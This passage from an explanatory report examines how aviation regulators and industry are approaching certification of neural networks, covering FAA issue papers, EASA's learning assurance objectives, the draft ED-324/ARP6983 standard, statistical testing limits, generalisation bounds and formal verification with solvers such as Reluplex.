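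The researchers left the version for autonomous taxiing to future work. Under the same guidelines, two networks serving a level B system would each have to reach level C and meet the objectives that the two-network design had avoided. The guidelines also allow a developer to pair a network with a conventional component that meets the system's full level by itself.

### Collins Aerospace and the cruising altitude

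Collins Aerospace, an avionics supplier, took a much simpler network to the FAA. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitude for a flight. A conventional algorithm can do this but needs a lot of computing power, so Collins used a compact neural network. The function only advises the pilot and is classed as level D. Collins engineer Kyle Ford told an industry panel that the network offered no new capability and that the company aimed to test the certification path (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*).

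Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe the evidence. The company began with a white paper on the network's layout and its operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which it is supposed to work. The white paper also covered where the training data came from, how engineers prepared it, and which tools and settings they used for training. Test results showed that the network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability. The FAA did not relax its demands even though the network was only a small part of a larger program.

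After working together for more than a year, by Ford's account, Collins and the FAA then agreed on a means of compliance. They recorded it in an *issue paper*, a document the FAA uses to settle questions that its existing guidance does not answer. This one applies to several of the FAA's Technical Standard Orders, which set minimum standards for particular types of equipment.

An issue paper settles how a company may show compliance, but the FAA still has to authorise the equipment. Neither Bezzecchi and colleagues nor Evans says whether the FAA has authorised a product that contains this network. Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that the project shows machine learning can be certified under existing processes. That seems fair for functions like this one, but Collins deliberately chose an easy case, in which a conventional program can supply the right answer for any test, as with the fuel-management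 networks Goodloe describes.

### The FAA's case-by-case method

The FAA wants to learn from projects like this before it writes general rules. It held technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023 and published its roadmap in 2024. As Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, applicants should use the existing rules where they work and settle the rest in issue papers. The FAA plans to start with narrow, low-risk functions and to gain experience on experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights, where fewer people on board are at risk. In the roadmap, the FAA also warns against treating AI like a person, because the people who design the system have to remain responsible for it.

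EASA instead published general objectives first and is now applying them to individual projects through special conditions and similar documents. It will not accept networks at level A or B at first.

Wes Ryan, who spent 20 years certifying new technology at the FAA and now works for Northrop Grumman, defended the American approach on the same panel as Ford. In Evans's report, Ryan contrasts it with trying to regulate every possibility in advance. Under the American approach, however, an applicant cannot know beforehand what evidence will be enough. Bezzecchi and colleagues therefore urge both regulators to publish more detailed papers on common uses. They also warn that if the United States and Europe require different evidence, the cost of satisfying both could keep networks off aircraft altogether.

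The FAA has indicated that it expects applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the trained network, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. It is wary of relying mainly on checks of the development process. Ford similarly argues that engineers should verify a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it contains a neural network. DO-178C is largely consistent with his view at level D, but from level C upwards it also requires evidence about unintended behaviour.

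### Arguing for a network at level A

The FAA and NASA are considering a different basis for approving software that existing standards do not suit. Instead of meeting a list of objectives, an applicant would show that the product has three *Overarching Properties*:

- *Intent*: the specified behaviour is what people actually want from the product.
- *Correctness*: the product behaves as specified under foreseeable operating conditions.
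- *Innocuity*: any part of the product that the specified behaviour does not need has no unacceptable effect.

The leftover line of code that silenced the landing-gear warning, for example, would violate innocuity. Applicants may choose their own evidence for each property. Luettig and colleagues built their safety argument this way for the network that identifies LEDs.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) examines a harder case, a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown, for instance when the pilots are incapacitated. Engineers at GE companies did the work with FAA sponsorship, but the report is not FAA policy. Three cameras each feed a network that estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle it is pointing. The flight management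 system combines the estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot. Losing the steering or steering wrongly could be catastrophic, so the system is classed as level A.

The example network is small and takes images reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. Its developers trained it on 179,327 simulated images of one runway, seen from one type of aircraft. Its squared error was four to six times as large on night images as on images from other conditions, even though the training set included night images. A network trained only on afternoon images did about 21 times worse at night than in the afternoon. A claim of correctness therefore depends heavily on which operating conditions the applicant has to foresee.

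Intent and correctness carry over to networks fairly well. For intent, Paul and colleagues require training data that suits the expected operating conditions. For correctness, they require separate data for the final tests, which they would keep from the developers so that nobody can tune the network to pass. The sign classifier's team lacked this safeguard when it retrained the network after failed tests.

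Innocuity is the difficult property, because nobody can divide a network into parts and say which ones the requirements call for. Paul and colleagues use a different argument instead. Engineers list every way the network could contribute to an unacceptable effect, then show that each one is covered by a requirement on either the network's own software or the equipment that receives its output. If the list is complete and every requirement is met, no part of the network can cause an unacceptable effect.

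The network can give a wrong position for an ordinary image unlike any in its training data. The report counts this as a failure condition because the error could steer the aircraft off the runway, even though the network is not expected to be right every time and so has not malfunctioned. The network cannot detect the error because it has no other information to compare its answer with. The report therefore requires the flight management system to announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

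The weak point is the list of failure conditions, which contains only what somebody thought of, whereas structural coverage analysis can reveal code that nobody was looking for. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove such a list complete. Their example also has a gap, because it does not require the three networks to differ from one another. If all three made the same mistake, their estimates would agree and the check would not detect it. Their report presents this redundancy only as a simple illustration, and a real design could require different networks, as the sign classifier did.

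The report also does not settle how to quantify a network's probability of failure, as engineers do for a sensor. This is a large omission at level A, where the allowed failure rate is lowest. It does not establish how to test whether a data set represents complicated surroundings, or how a filter should recognise an abnormal image. The report sets out what an applicant at level A would have to show, but much of the evidence would need methods that do not exist yet.

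### PilotEye

PilotEye is a vision network that its developers, the American avionics maker Avidyne and the Swiss company Daedalean, want to install in aircraft at level C. They designed it to use cameras to spot other air traffic, including drones, gliders and aircraft that do not broadcast their position. In December 2021, Avidyne applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft design. EASA is also reviewing the project, according to Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*.

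The expected certification date has slipped repeatedly. In May 2023, *The AI co-pilots set to feature on general aviation aircraft first* (Hughes, 2023) reported that Avidyne was aiming for certification that year. Daedalean later expected it by the end of 2024 or early 2025, according to Warwick's *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use*. By June 2025, the forecast was the end of that year, according to AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025).

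At that point, the regulators had completed two of their four audits, which normally cover planning, development, verification and the finished software, in that order. They had therefore not yet audited verification, the stage where a neural network has the most trouble meeting DO-178C.

Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told Scerri at the 2025 Paris Airshow that the company had developed a certification method with the FAA and EASA. He told AOPA that nobody had begun a practical test of the new concepts before this project. If so, part of the delay probably comes from developing the method during the project, though the companies' early forecasts may also have been too optimistic.

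Both regulators were still reviewing PilotEye in October 2025. In January 2026, the aerospace company Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. Destinus (2026) said Daedalean would continue its civil aviation work alongside defence work. In September 2026, *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) still listed PilotEye among the AI products coming to general aviation, nearly five years after Avidyne applied. It is not clear whether either regulator has finished its review.

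## Learning assurance: checking the data and training

Daedalean, the company behind PilotEye, also helped devise the process that EASA now sets out for developers of such networks. From July 2019 to March 2020, Daedalean and EASA studied how to show that a neural network is fit for use in an aircraft. They proposed *learning assurance*, which extends the usual checks on development to the data and the training.

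EASA offers guidance to companies seeking approval in Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024). It defines learning assurance as planned work that gives adequate confidence "that errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The resulting component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise well and be robust, meaning it keeps working in difficult conditions.

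Learning assurance is similar to development assurance, but it addresses errors in the data and training instead of the design and code. Developers still need traceability, but they trace each image in a data set to its source. None of the learning objectives requires a reviewer to trace a weight to a requirement.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left arm goes down from the system's requirements to the code, and the right arm goes back up through tests of larger and larger parts. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) explains how EASA and Daedalean turned the V into a W in their first report, published in 2020. In the first V, the developer works down from requirements through data to training, then back up to verify the trained network. In the second, the developer converts the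 network into a program for the aircraft's computer and verifies that program. Both verifications are necessary because the trained network differs slightly from the software that runs on the aircraft.

EASA labels each objective by topic: DA for planning and requirements, DM for data management, LM for learning, and IMP for implementation on the aircraft. EASA tested whether the objectives were practical by applying them to Daedalean's Visual Landing System, which finds runways in images from a camera on the aircraft's nose. The system calculates the aircraft's position relative to the runway and shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct descent path. It is meant for small aircraft landing on hard-surface runways in clear daytime weather.

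The example is incomplete. Daedalean did not write all the requirements a real application would need, and its test flights used uncertified commercial graphics chips.

### Requirements and the operational design domain

The developer first works out what the rest of the system needs from the network (DA-02), such as how accurately it must locate a runway. The developer then lists the conditions that make up the operational design domain (DA-03). For the landing system, these include altitude, angle of descent, sideways offset, distance to the runway, time of day and weather. The camera adds brightness and contrast to the list.

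The developer also sets data requirements (DA-04), which cover the accuracy of the labels, the origin of each image and the degree of separation between training and test data. Experts in the aircraft system and in machine learning then review the list of conditions and the range of each (DA-07).

Some requirements emerge only during training. Suppose the network turns out to be unreliable when the sun is low, and the developer decides to exclude those hours. This exclusion is a derived requirement. As under DO-178C, the developer must pass it to the safety assessors (DA-08), who may find that pilots need the system most during those hours.

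The definition of the domain affects every later step. If nobody lists snow on the ground as a condition, nobody will check whether the data includes it, and the network could pass every test even though its training and test data contained no snow-covered runways.

### Data management

The developer collects images that match the domain (DM-01) and may add artificial ones to fill gaps. In supervised learning, each image also needs a label giving the right answer (DM-02). People labelled the landing system's images by marking the four corners of the runway. A misplaced mark in the training data teaches the network a wrong answer, and one in the test data can hide a mistake by the network. Several people therefore labelled and checked the images independently. Daedalean also checked the labels using ISO 2859-1, a standard for inspecting batches of goods by sampling.

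Objectives DM-03 and DM-04 cover preparing the images. Daedalean converted them to a standard colour format, removed irrelevant parts and sometimes adjusted the brightness or contrast. It recorded every change so that anyone could repeat the process from the original image. DM-05 covers calculating useful quantities from raw data, such as speed from positions and times. This objective did not apply because this type of network learns directly from the pixels.

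The developer then divides the data into three sets (DM-06): a *training set* for adjusting the weights, a *validation set* for choosing between versions of the network, and a *test set* for measuring the final version's performance. Daedalean took account of which runway and landing each image came from when it split the data, so that the test set included runways the network had never seen. Consecutive frames from one landing are almost identical, so if they were split at random, a network could do well on the test set by remembering the training set. A separate group created the test set, and the developers had no access to it.

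EASA wants the test set to consist mainly of real data. It makes an exception for networks that imitate an existing program, because the program can supply the right answers. Collins Aerospace's cruising-altitude network appears to be one of these.

DM-07 requires the developer to verify that the data is correct, complete and representative. *Complete* data covers every part of the domain, and *representative* data has the same mix of conditions that the aircraft will meet in service. The developer can check both by dividing each condition into ranges and counting the images in every combination. Eight conditions with five ranges each give 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. A million images would average fewer than three per combination, and most images from real flights would fall into far fewer combinations.

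Counting also misses anything that isn't on the list, and EASA acknowledges that nobody can list every background that might appear in an image. For the landing system, Daedalean therefore added a statistical method that estimates whether images resemble those expected in service. EASA cites MLEAP, an EU-funded research project, which found that developers must assess completeness case by case, usually with a lot of expert judgement. Learning assurance is weak here because its other results depend on the data, and there is no standard test of whether the data is good enough.

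### Training

Before training starts, the developer describes the network's layout (LM-01) and sets requirements for the training (LM-02). These include how to measure error, how to choose the starting weights and what performance to expect on each data set. Setting performance targets in advance makes it harder to pick ones that the network happens to meet. The developer must also confirm that the network will not keep learning in service.

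Daedalean trained its network with TensorFlow, a free software library. A developer who relies on such tools for evidence that the network is sound has to show that the tools can be trusted (LM-03). Daedalean relied on its tools for as little evidence as possible and planned to get most of it from tests of the finished network. An error in TensorFlow would then matter only if it made the network worse, and the tests should reveal that.

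LM-04 requires numerical limits on how much worse the network could perform in service than in development, although theoretical limits for large networks are often too loose to be useful. The developer also records how the error changed during training (LM-05) and any later simplifications, such as removing weights that contribute little (LM-06).

LM-07 requires the developer to balance two kinds of error. A network that is too simple makes the same mistakes whatever data it learns from. A very flexible network may learn accidental details of its examples, and would turn out differently if some of them changed. Daedalean chose a flexible design and trained it several times on slightly different data to show that each version scored about the same, so the result did not depend on a few particular landings.

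### Verification of the trained network

The developer then runs the network on the test set (LM-09) and tests it against its requirements (LM-10). The landing system's requirements limit the errors over a sequence of images, because conventional software combines the network's successive outputs before the pilot sees the result.

The developer also examines how the network responds to changes. LM-11 covers changes in training, such as a few wrong labels. LM-12 covers small changes in the input, such as camera noise. LM-13 covers fog and other adverse conditions, images from outside the domain, and images designed to mislead the network. For LM-14, Daedalean compared the network's results on runways it had trained on with its results on new ones.

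Daedalean also calculated how the network's errors would affect the guidance. If a runway appears 20 pixels wide, for example, a one-pixel error in its width changes the estimated distance by about 5%. The same error matters less when the aircraft is closer and the runway looks wider, so an average error in pixels does not show whether the guidance is safe.

If the network fails, the developer can improve the data or the training. EASA warns that this may invalidate the test set, because its images have influenced the design, and the developer may need a new one. Cima and colleagues corrected the first report's description of this step, which could have been read as allowing developers to tune a network on the test set.

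Once the network passes, the developer writes a description of it (LM-15) and confirms that the verification is complete (LM-16). The tests must cover every pair of conditions in the domain. Eight conditions form 28 pairs, and with five ranges per condition each pair has 25 combinations, for a total of 700 pairwise combinations. This is far more practical than covering all 390,625 combinations of the eight conditions. But a network that fails only when the sun is low, the runway is wet and the aircraft is far away could pass, because the tests might cover each pair of those conditions without combining all three.

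EASA intends this last check to help show that the network has no unintended behaviour, which is also the purpose of structural coverage in DO-178C. But covering pairs of conditions shows only that the developer tested the conditions somebody listed.

### From the trained network to the aircraft

To convert the network for use in flight, the developer removes the parts used only in training, fixes the weights as constants and often changes the file format. The developer has to identify each change and check its effect (IMP-04). If a change alters the network's behaviour, as storing the weights with fewer digits does, the developer has to make it earlier, under LM-06, so that the first verification covers it. Turning the converted network into a program is ordinary software work, for which EASA expects developers to follow DO-178C (IMP-05).

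The second verification repeats much of the first. The developer shows that the conversion preserved the network's properties (IMP-06) and examines any differences between the training computer and the one used for verification (IMP-07). The developer then runs the converted network on the test set again (IMP-08) and repeats the checks of small changes and adverse conditions (IMP-09 and IMP-10). Finally, the developer tests the network on the aircraft's own computer, connected to the real camera (IMP-11). Daedalean planned to do most of its verification at this stage, but it did not have the final hardware, so the example gives little evidence of how well these steps work in practice.

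In another review of the data (DM-08), the developer confirms that the domain was well chosen, the data sets met their requirements and the test set covered the domain. For the landing system, Daedalean could show that its developers had not used the test set, because nobody labelled it until testing began.

### From research to proposed rules

In their second project, from July 2020 to May 2021, EASA and Daedalean studied a network that detects other aircraft. They examined how to convert networks for use in flight, explain their output, and check them during operation. By the end, they had investigated every step of the W-shaped process.

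EASA published its first concept paper in December 2021. The concept papers classify systems by how much authority a person hands over:

- **Level 1:** the person makes every decision and carries out every action, with help from the system. The landing system belongs here because it only displays information.
- **Level 2:** the system can choose and carry out actions, but a person oversees it and can override it. EASA's example is an experimental Boeing system that steers an airliner between the runway and the gate while the crew watch.
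- **Level 3:** the system has full authority, either with a person monitoring it remotely or with nobody involved.

These levels are separate from design assurance levels, which depend on how much harm a failure could do. A system that only displays information can still cause an accident if the information is wrong and the pilot trusts it.

The first concept paper covered Level 1, and Issue 2 added Level 2. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (2024) reported that EASA expected to have Level 3 guidance by the end of 2025. The agency released that guidance in June 2026 as a proposed Issue 3. According to EASA (2026), the proposal also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and stated knowledge. It completes EASA's planned series of concept papers.

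| Document | Date | Main content | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First EASA and Daedalean report | 2020 | The W-shaped process, applied to landing guidance | Completed research |
| Second EASA and Daedalean report | 2021 | Conversion, explanation and checks during operation | Completed research |
| Concept paper, Issue 2 | March 2024 | Objectives for Levels 1 and 2 | Published guidance, not binding |
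| NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | Detailed specifications for trustworthy AI | Proposed rules, apparently not yet adopted |
| Concept paper, Issue 3 | June 2026 | Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Still a proposal; comments closed on 12 August |

The concept papers contain guidance and are not law. EASA began to turn that guidance into rules with NPA 2025-07, a *notice of proposed amendment*, which it uses to consult the public on new rules.

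The timetable depends largely on the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 108 requires the EU to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it makes aviation rules for AI with a safety role. EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as its response to those requirements. The agency wants a single set of specifications that it could later extend to other parts of aviation.

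Under the concept paper, EASA first writes general rules on AI, then works out what each field, such as aircraft design or air traffic control, needs in addition. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the agency was moving toward requirements for individual fields. In 2024, the plan was to complete the rulemaking at the end of 2027. The EU has since simplified some of its AI rules, with final approval from the Council in June 2026, according to *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026). It is unclear whether that gives aviation more time.

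EASA also wants an industry standard that applicants can use to comply with the new rules, as they use DO-178C for conventional software, but the one it has in mind is behind schedule.

### ED-324/ARP6983

The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE that wrote the Statement of Concerns is now writing this standard. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE International calls it ARP6983. It uses the W-shaped process and learning assurance, and leaves the existing standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware unchanged.

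Its central concept is the *machine learning constituent*, which consists of one or more trained models and the data processing they need to run. SAE International and EUROCAE explain that developers treat the constituent as a single unit for assurance. For the landing system, it might include the network, the code that crops each image and the code that converts the network's output into runway corners.

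The Air Current, an aviation news service, describes the constituent as an extra level between the aircraft system and individual pieces of software or hardware. This level is useful because a network's accuracy depends on the code around it. If that code crops the image differently on the aircraft than it did in training, the runway corners may be wrong even if every program works as specified. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that developers therefore have to check the parts together, rather than separately, to find out whether the installed network still performs as it did after training.

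The first edition covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. Labelled examples give the developer correct answers to compare with the network's output. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning and other methods in a second edition. The first edition also excludes information security and human factors.

The standard was still unpublished in late October 2026. The committee's first ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened a public consultation that August, and the committee scheduled a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for June. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, later listed the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The standard's collection of worked examples is not due until June 2027, so the first applicants may have to work without it.

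Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the delay is EASA's main concern, because the agency needs the standard for the rules that the AI Act requires. EASA will recognise the standard only if it continues to serve both aircraft and air traffic control, covers the whole development of a machine learning constituent, and reflects experience from a wide range of projects.

### Why levels A and B are excluded

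Developers cannot use the draft standard for software above level C, and EASA will not initially accept networks at level A or B. These limits exclude any function where the network's failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

EASA sets this limit because it has little experience of how systems developed under its guidance perform in service, and because it lacks accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. It is stricter about unsupervised learning, in which a network finds patterns in unlabelled data, and accepts such networks only at level D, partly because it is even harder to set limits on their errors in service.

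SAE International and EUROCAE describe the ceiling as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. It also reflects what the committee could agree on. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the members, including the regulators, have not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. EASA and the committee set the limit because nobody knows how to produce enough evidence. Neither has cited a network that failed in a critical role. EASA plans to review the limit as experience grows.

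The ceiling affects EASA's own example, the landing system, which the agency says could contribute to a hazardous failure. That normally calls for level B, so EASA would probably not approve the function yet. The example still shows how the objectives apply to a real function.

EASA also does not let developers lower the assurance level of items inside a machine learning constituent. This seems to rule out the design in *Runway Sign Classifier*, where two different networks, each at level D, served a level C system. EASA would require a network to meet the full demands of its level even if a second network checked its answers.

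The limits do not match exactly for air traffic control, which has its own scale of assurance levels. The draft standard allows networks at the second-strictest of Europe's four software levels for these systems, but EASA excludes that level for now. The committee therefore accepts slightly more risk there than EASA does, although the two agree on the limit for aircraft.

### Judging the process or the finished network

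According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has a different objection, that the draft standard puts too much emphasis on how a company developed a network and too little on the network that will fly. In meetings with industry, the agency listed six characteristics that it expects applicants to set requirements for and then demonstrate.

| Characteristic | What it describes | Example for runway detection |
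|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output matches the right answers in the data | Distance between the predicted corners and the marked ones |
| Behaviour | What the network does inside and outside its operational design domain | Its output for a runway in daylight, and for one at night |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error when the network makes predictions | The likely error at an airport it has never seen |
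| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is | How far the pilot can rely on the estimated position |
| Sensitivity | How much a change in the input changes the output | How far the corners move when the image is slightly noisy |
| Data completeness | Whether the data covers all valid inputs | Images from every distance and in every kind of weather |

The argument for the FAA's position is that a company can follow every step, keep perfect records and still produce a poor network. Rushby raised the same difficulty for conventional software when he asked why more careful work should lower the failure rate. But decades of safe flights with software developed under DO-178C and its earlier editions give regulators some reason to trust that process. Learning assurance has no such record, and EASA cites this lack of experience as a reason for its own limits.

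The committee answered some of these concerns in its presentation to the FAA in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE say the standard is based on performance because safety in machine learning depends on reaching set thresholds and deciding how much error is acceptable. System-level requirements determine how well the network must perform and how good its data must be. The process then limits development mistakes and unintended behaviour, with stricter objectives where a failure would do more harm.

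A neural network is expected to make some errors, so an installed model can be "correct" only in the sense that its errors stay within the required limits. The developer has to demonstrate this by measurement, as the FAA wants. The presentation oversimplifies by describing an installed model as ordinary software that is either correct and approved or incorrect and not approved.

The best argument for checking the process is that measurements can be misleading. The runway sign classifier's developers, for example, retrained it after seeing its mistakes on the test images, and nobody could discover this by examining the finished network. A reviewer would need records of who used the test images and when, and learning assurance requires this kind of evidence. Data completeness, one of the FAA's characteristics, also describes the data rather than the network.

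The FAA's definition of unintended behaviour is also incomplete, because it covers only what a network does outside its operational design domain. If the landing system misplaces a runway on a clear day, the FAA would count this as part of the expected error, even though no requirement specified it. A rare but dangerous mistake could then go unnoticed in an average error, unless the applicant also sets requirements for the worst cases.

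AIA, the trade association for American manufacturers, argues that regulators should build on existing rules and introduce new means of compliance only where there are real gaps. The committee says its standard follows this approach because it covers only what is new about machine learning.

In practice, the two approaches overlap a good deal. EASA's objectives require developers to measure performance on the test set (LM-09), sensitivity to small changes (LM-12), errors on new data (LM-14) and the completeness of the data (DM-07). A company that followed them would have most of the measurements the FAA wants. It would still have to turn these measurements into requirements for the finished network, and the FAA would have to decide how much weight to give the records of how the company developed it.

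## Testing and proof as substitutes for reading the code

Even if nobody can review a network's weights, its developer can offer evidence about what the network does. Tests measure how often it fails on a sample of inputs, but they cannot establish very low failure rates. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated range if the developer can specify exactly what the network should do.

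### How many tests a failure rate needs

Suppose a network fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in service, and each test is an independent draw from those inputs. The chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, a developer needs so many tests that a network failing at rate p would pass them all only 5% of the time. If α stands for that 5%, then:

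e^(−pn) = α, so n = ln(1/α) / p

The natural logarithm of 1/0.05 is about 3, so the developer needs roughly 3/p tests without failure. If each test is an hour of flight, the aviation limits require the following amounts of testing. The last column uses the fleet from Rushby's calculation, 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Failure rate to show | Level with this limit | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
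|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ per hour | D | 3,000 | 4 days |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | C | 300,000 | 1 year |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | B | 30 million | 100 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | A | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

A single failure during testing raises the time needed to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour from 300,000 hours to about 474,000. Retraining the network to correct the failure produces a different network, so the count of test hours starts again.

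Tests on images are much quicker, but they are rarely independent. A camera that takes 30 frames a second collects 300,000 images in under three hours. If all of them come from one clear afternoon at one airport, they reveal little about any other airport.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that nobody can show by testing that software meets the failure rates required at level A. They also considered two ways around this. The first is to extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as developers fix faults, but they found that this still takes far too much testing. The second is to run several separately written programs and compare their answers. If two programs each failed independently once in 100,000 hours, they would fail together only once in 10 billion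 hours. But the developer would have to show that the failures are independent, and testing for joint failures that rare takes as long as testing any other system to the same rate. The two-network sign reader has the same problem.

Their argument applies to all software, including programs written by hand. Regulators rely on evidence from development assurance for handwritten programs, but a neural network's developer can supply much less of it.

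### Generalisation bounds

A *generalisation bound* limits how much worse a network could do on new inputs than on the data its developer has. EASA's learning assurance asks developers for limits of this kind. The simplest one uses the test set. With confidence 1 − α, and n independent test images:

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

For 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the added term is √(3/20,000), or about 0.012. A network that misses 1% of the runways in the test set will therefore miss at most about 2.2% of runways in new images from the same source. This bound is useful, but it is far above one failure in 100,000.

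A bound based on the training images has to be much looser, because the training program chose the weights to fit those images. The bound must hold for every network that training could have produced. If there are N of them, ln N is added to ln(1/α) in the formula. A small network with 13,000 32-bit weights has 2⁴¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so ln N is about 288,000. With 100,000 training images, this adds √(288,000/200,000) = 1.2 to the bound. The bound on the error rate is then at least 120%, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%. Reducing the added amount to 0.01 would take about 1.4 billion images.

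The result is so poor because the bound allows for the worst case, in which training finds weights that fit the training images but fail on all others. Training rarely goes that badly. Researchers have tighter bounds that account for how training finds the weights, but for large networks these are often still too loose to use.

EASA looked for practical alternatives in its two-year MLEAP project. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis studied whether data is representative, what guarantees of generalisation are possible, and how robust models and training methods are. EASA reports that they identified some methods and tools, assessed them on complex aviation examples, and proposed a development pipeline that puts the W-shaped process into practice.

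### A proposal for statistical certificates

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certifying networks by sampling. A regulator would first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the network must tolerate, such as glare or sensor noise. The developer would then estimate the failure probability with two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which do not need access to the weights.

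RoMA takes an image the network classifies correctly and makes many randomly altered copies. For each copy, it records the highest score the network gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), RoMA can calculate how often a score would be high enough to cause a failure, even if no score in the sample was that high. The other tool, gRoMA, repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

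This method needs far fewer tests than the 3/p formula because it uses a bell curve to estimate the chance of failures too rare to appear in the tests. Suppose the wrong answers score 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a score of 0.5 would cause a failure. That is six standard deviations above the average, which a normal distribution exceeds about once in a billion times. A thousand samples are enough to estimate the average and the spread, but they cannot show that the scores still follow the curve so far from the average. RoMA checks whether the scores look normal and transforms them if they don't, but this check uses the same thousand samples. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling could miss a narrow region of failures and so certify an unsafe network.

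RoMA has been accurate where researchers could check it. On some small aviation networks, its estimates differed from the exact probabilities by less than 1%. For a language model given text with typing errors, it estimated a robustness of 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. But that 0.17-percentage-point error is more than a million times larger than 10⁻⁹, the limit that Levy and Perl apply to their main example, an emergency braking camera. The example is illustrative and contains no measured failure rate. Levy and Perl suggest calculating the sample size in advance with Hoeffding's inequality, the result behind the test-set bound above. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, this requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ images.

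The most important assumption is that test conditions match those in service. Levy and Perl accept that the certified failure rate no longer applies if the two differ materially. The 3/p formula and the generalisation bounds depend on the same assumption. If a developer draws tests from the wrong mix of conditions, running more of them increases confidence in an incorrect failure rate.

### What a proof may replace

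DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with *formal methods*, which analyze software mathematically. Developers must state each property in a notation with an exact meaning and justify every assumption. The method must also be *sound*, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false. Developers must still run some tests on the aircraft's computer, because a proof about a program does not show that the hardware runs it correctly.

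Proof can replace structural coverage only under strict conditions. Among other things, the developer must show that the requirements are complete and that the program contains no extraneous code. A proof covers only the stated property, so these conditions are meant to catch behaviour that no stated property covers. They are also the hardest conditions for a neural network to meet.

### How a solver checks a network

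The alarm network with three ReLUs shows how a proof works. Its output should be zero for every x from 0 to 10:

output = max(0, x − 5) − 2·max(0, x − 6) + max(0, x − 7)

A program called a *solver* searches for a violation, for example an input that gives an output of 0.5 or more. Once the solver has assumed which ReLUs are on and which are off, the rest of the network is simple linear arithmetic, and standard methods can find the largest output. The solver therefore splits the problem into cases:

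| Range of x | ReLUs that are on | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 5 to 6 | first | x − 5 | 1 |
| 6 to 7 | first and second | 7 − x | 1 |
| 7 to 10 | all three | 0 | 0 |

The solver reports a counterexample between 5 and 6, where x = 5.5 gives 0.5. The tests at 0 and 8 missed this fault. If the requirement had been that the output never exceeds 1, every case would have satisfied it, and the solver would have proved the requirement for all numbers between 0 and 10, which no amount of testing could do.

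A network with 300 ReLUs has far too many cases to check one by one, so a solver has to avoid most of the splitting. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Their solver, also called Reluplex, guesses a value for every unit and adjusts the values until they are all consistent. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after repairing it five times. It also calculates the range of each ReLU's input. In the alarm network, for example, if x is between 8 and 10, all three ReLUs must be on and there is nothing to split. On real networks, Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often settled the rest.

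### ACAS Xu

"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" reports tests of the solver on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu advises the aircraft to turn left or right, either weakly (1.5 degrees per second) or strongly (3 degrees per second), or reports "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is necessary.

Engineers described how aircraft move and how undesirable collisions and unnecessary alerts are, and an optimisation program worked out which of these five advisories was best in each situation. Nobody wrote rules for choosing between them. The program produced a table of 120 million situations with a score for each advisory, or 600 million numbers in all, according to Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*.

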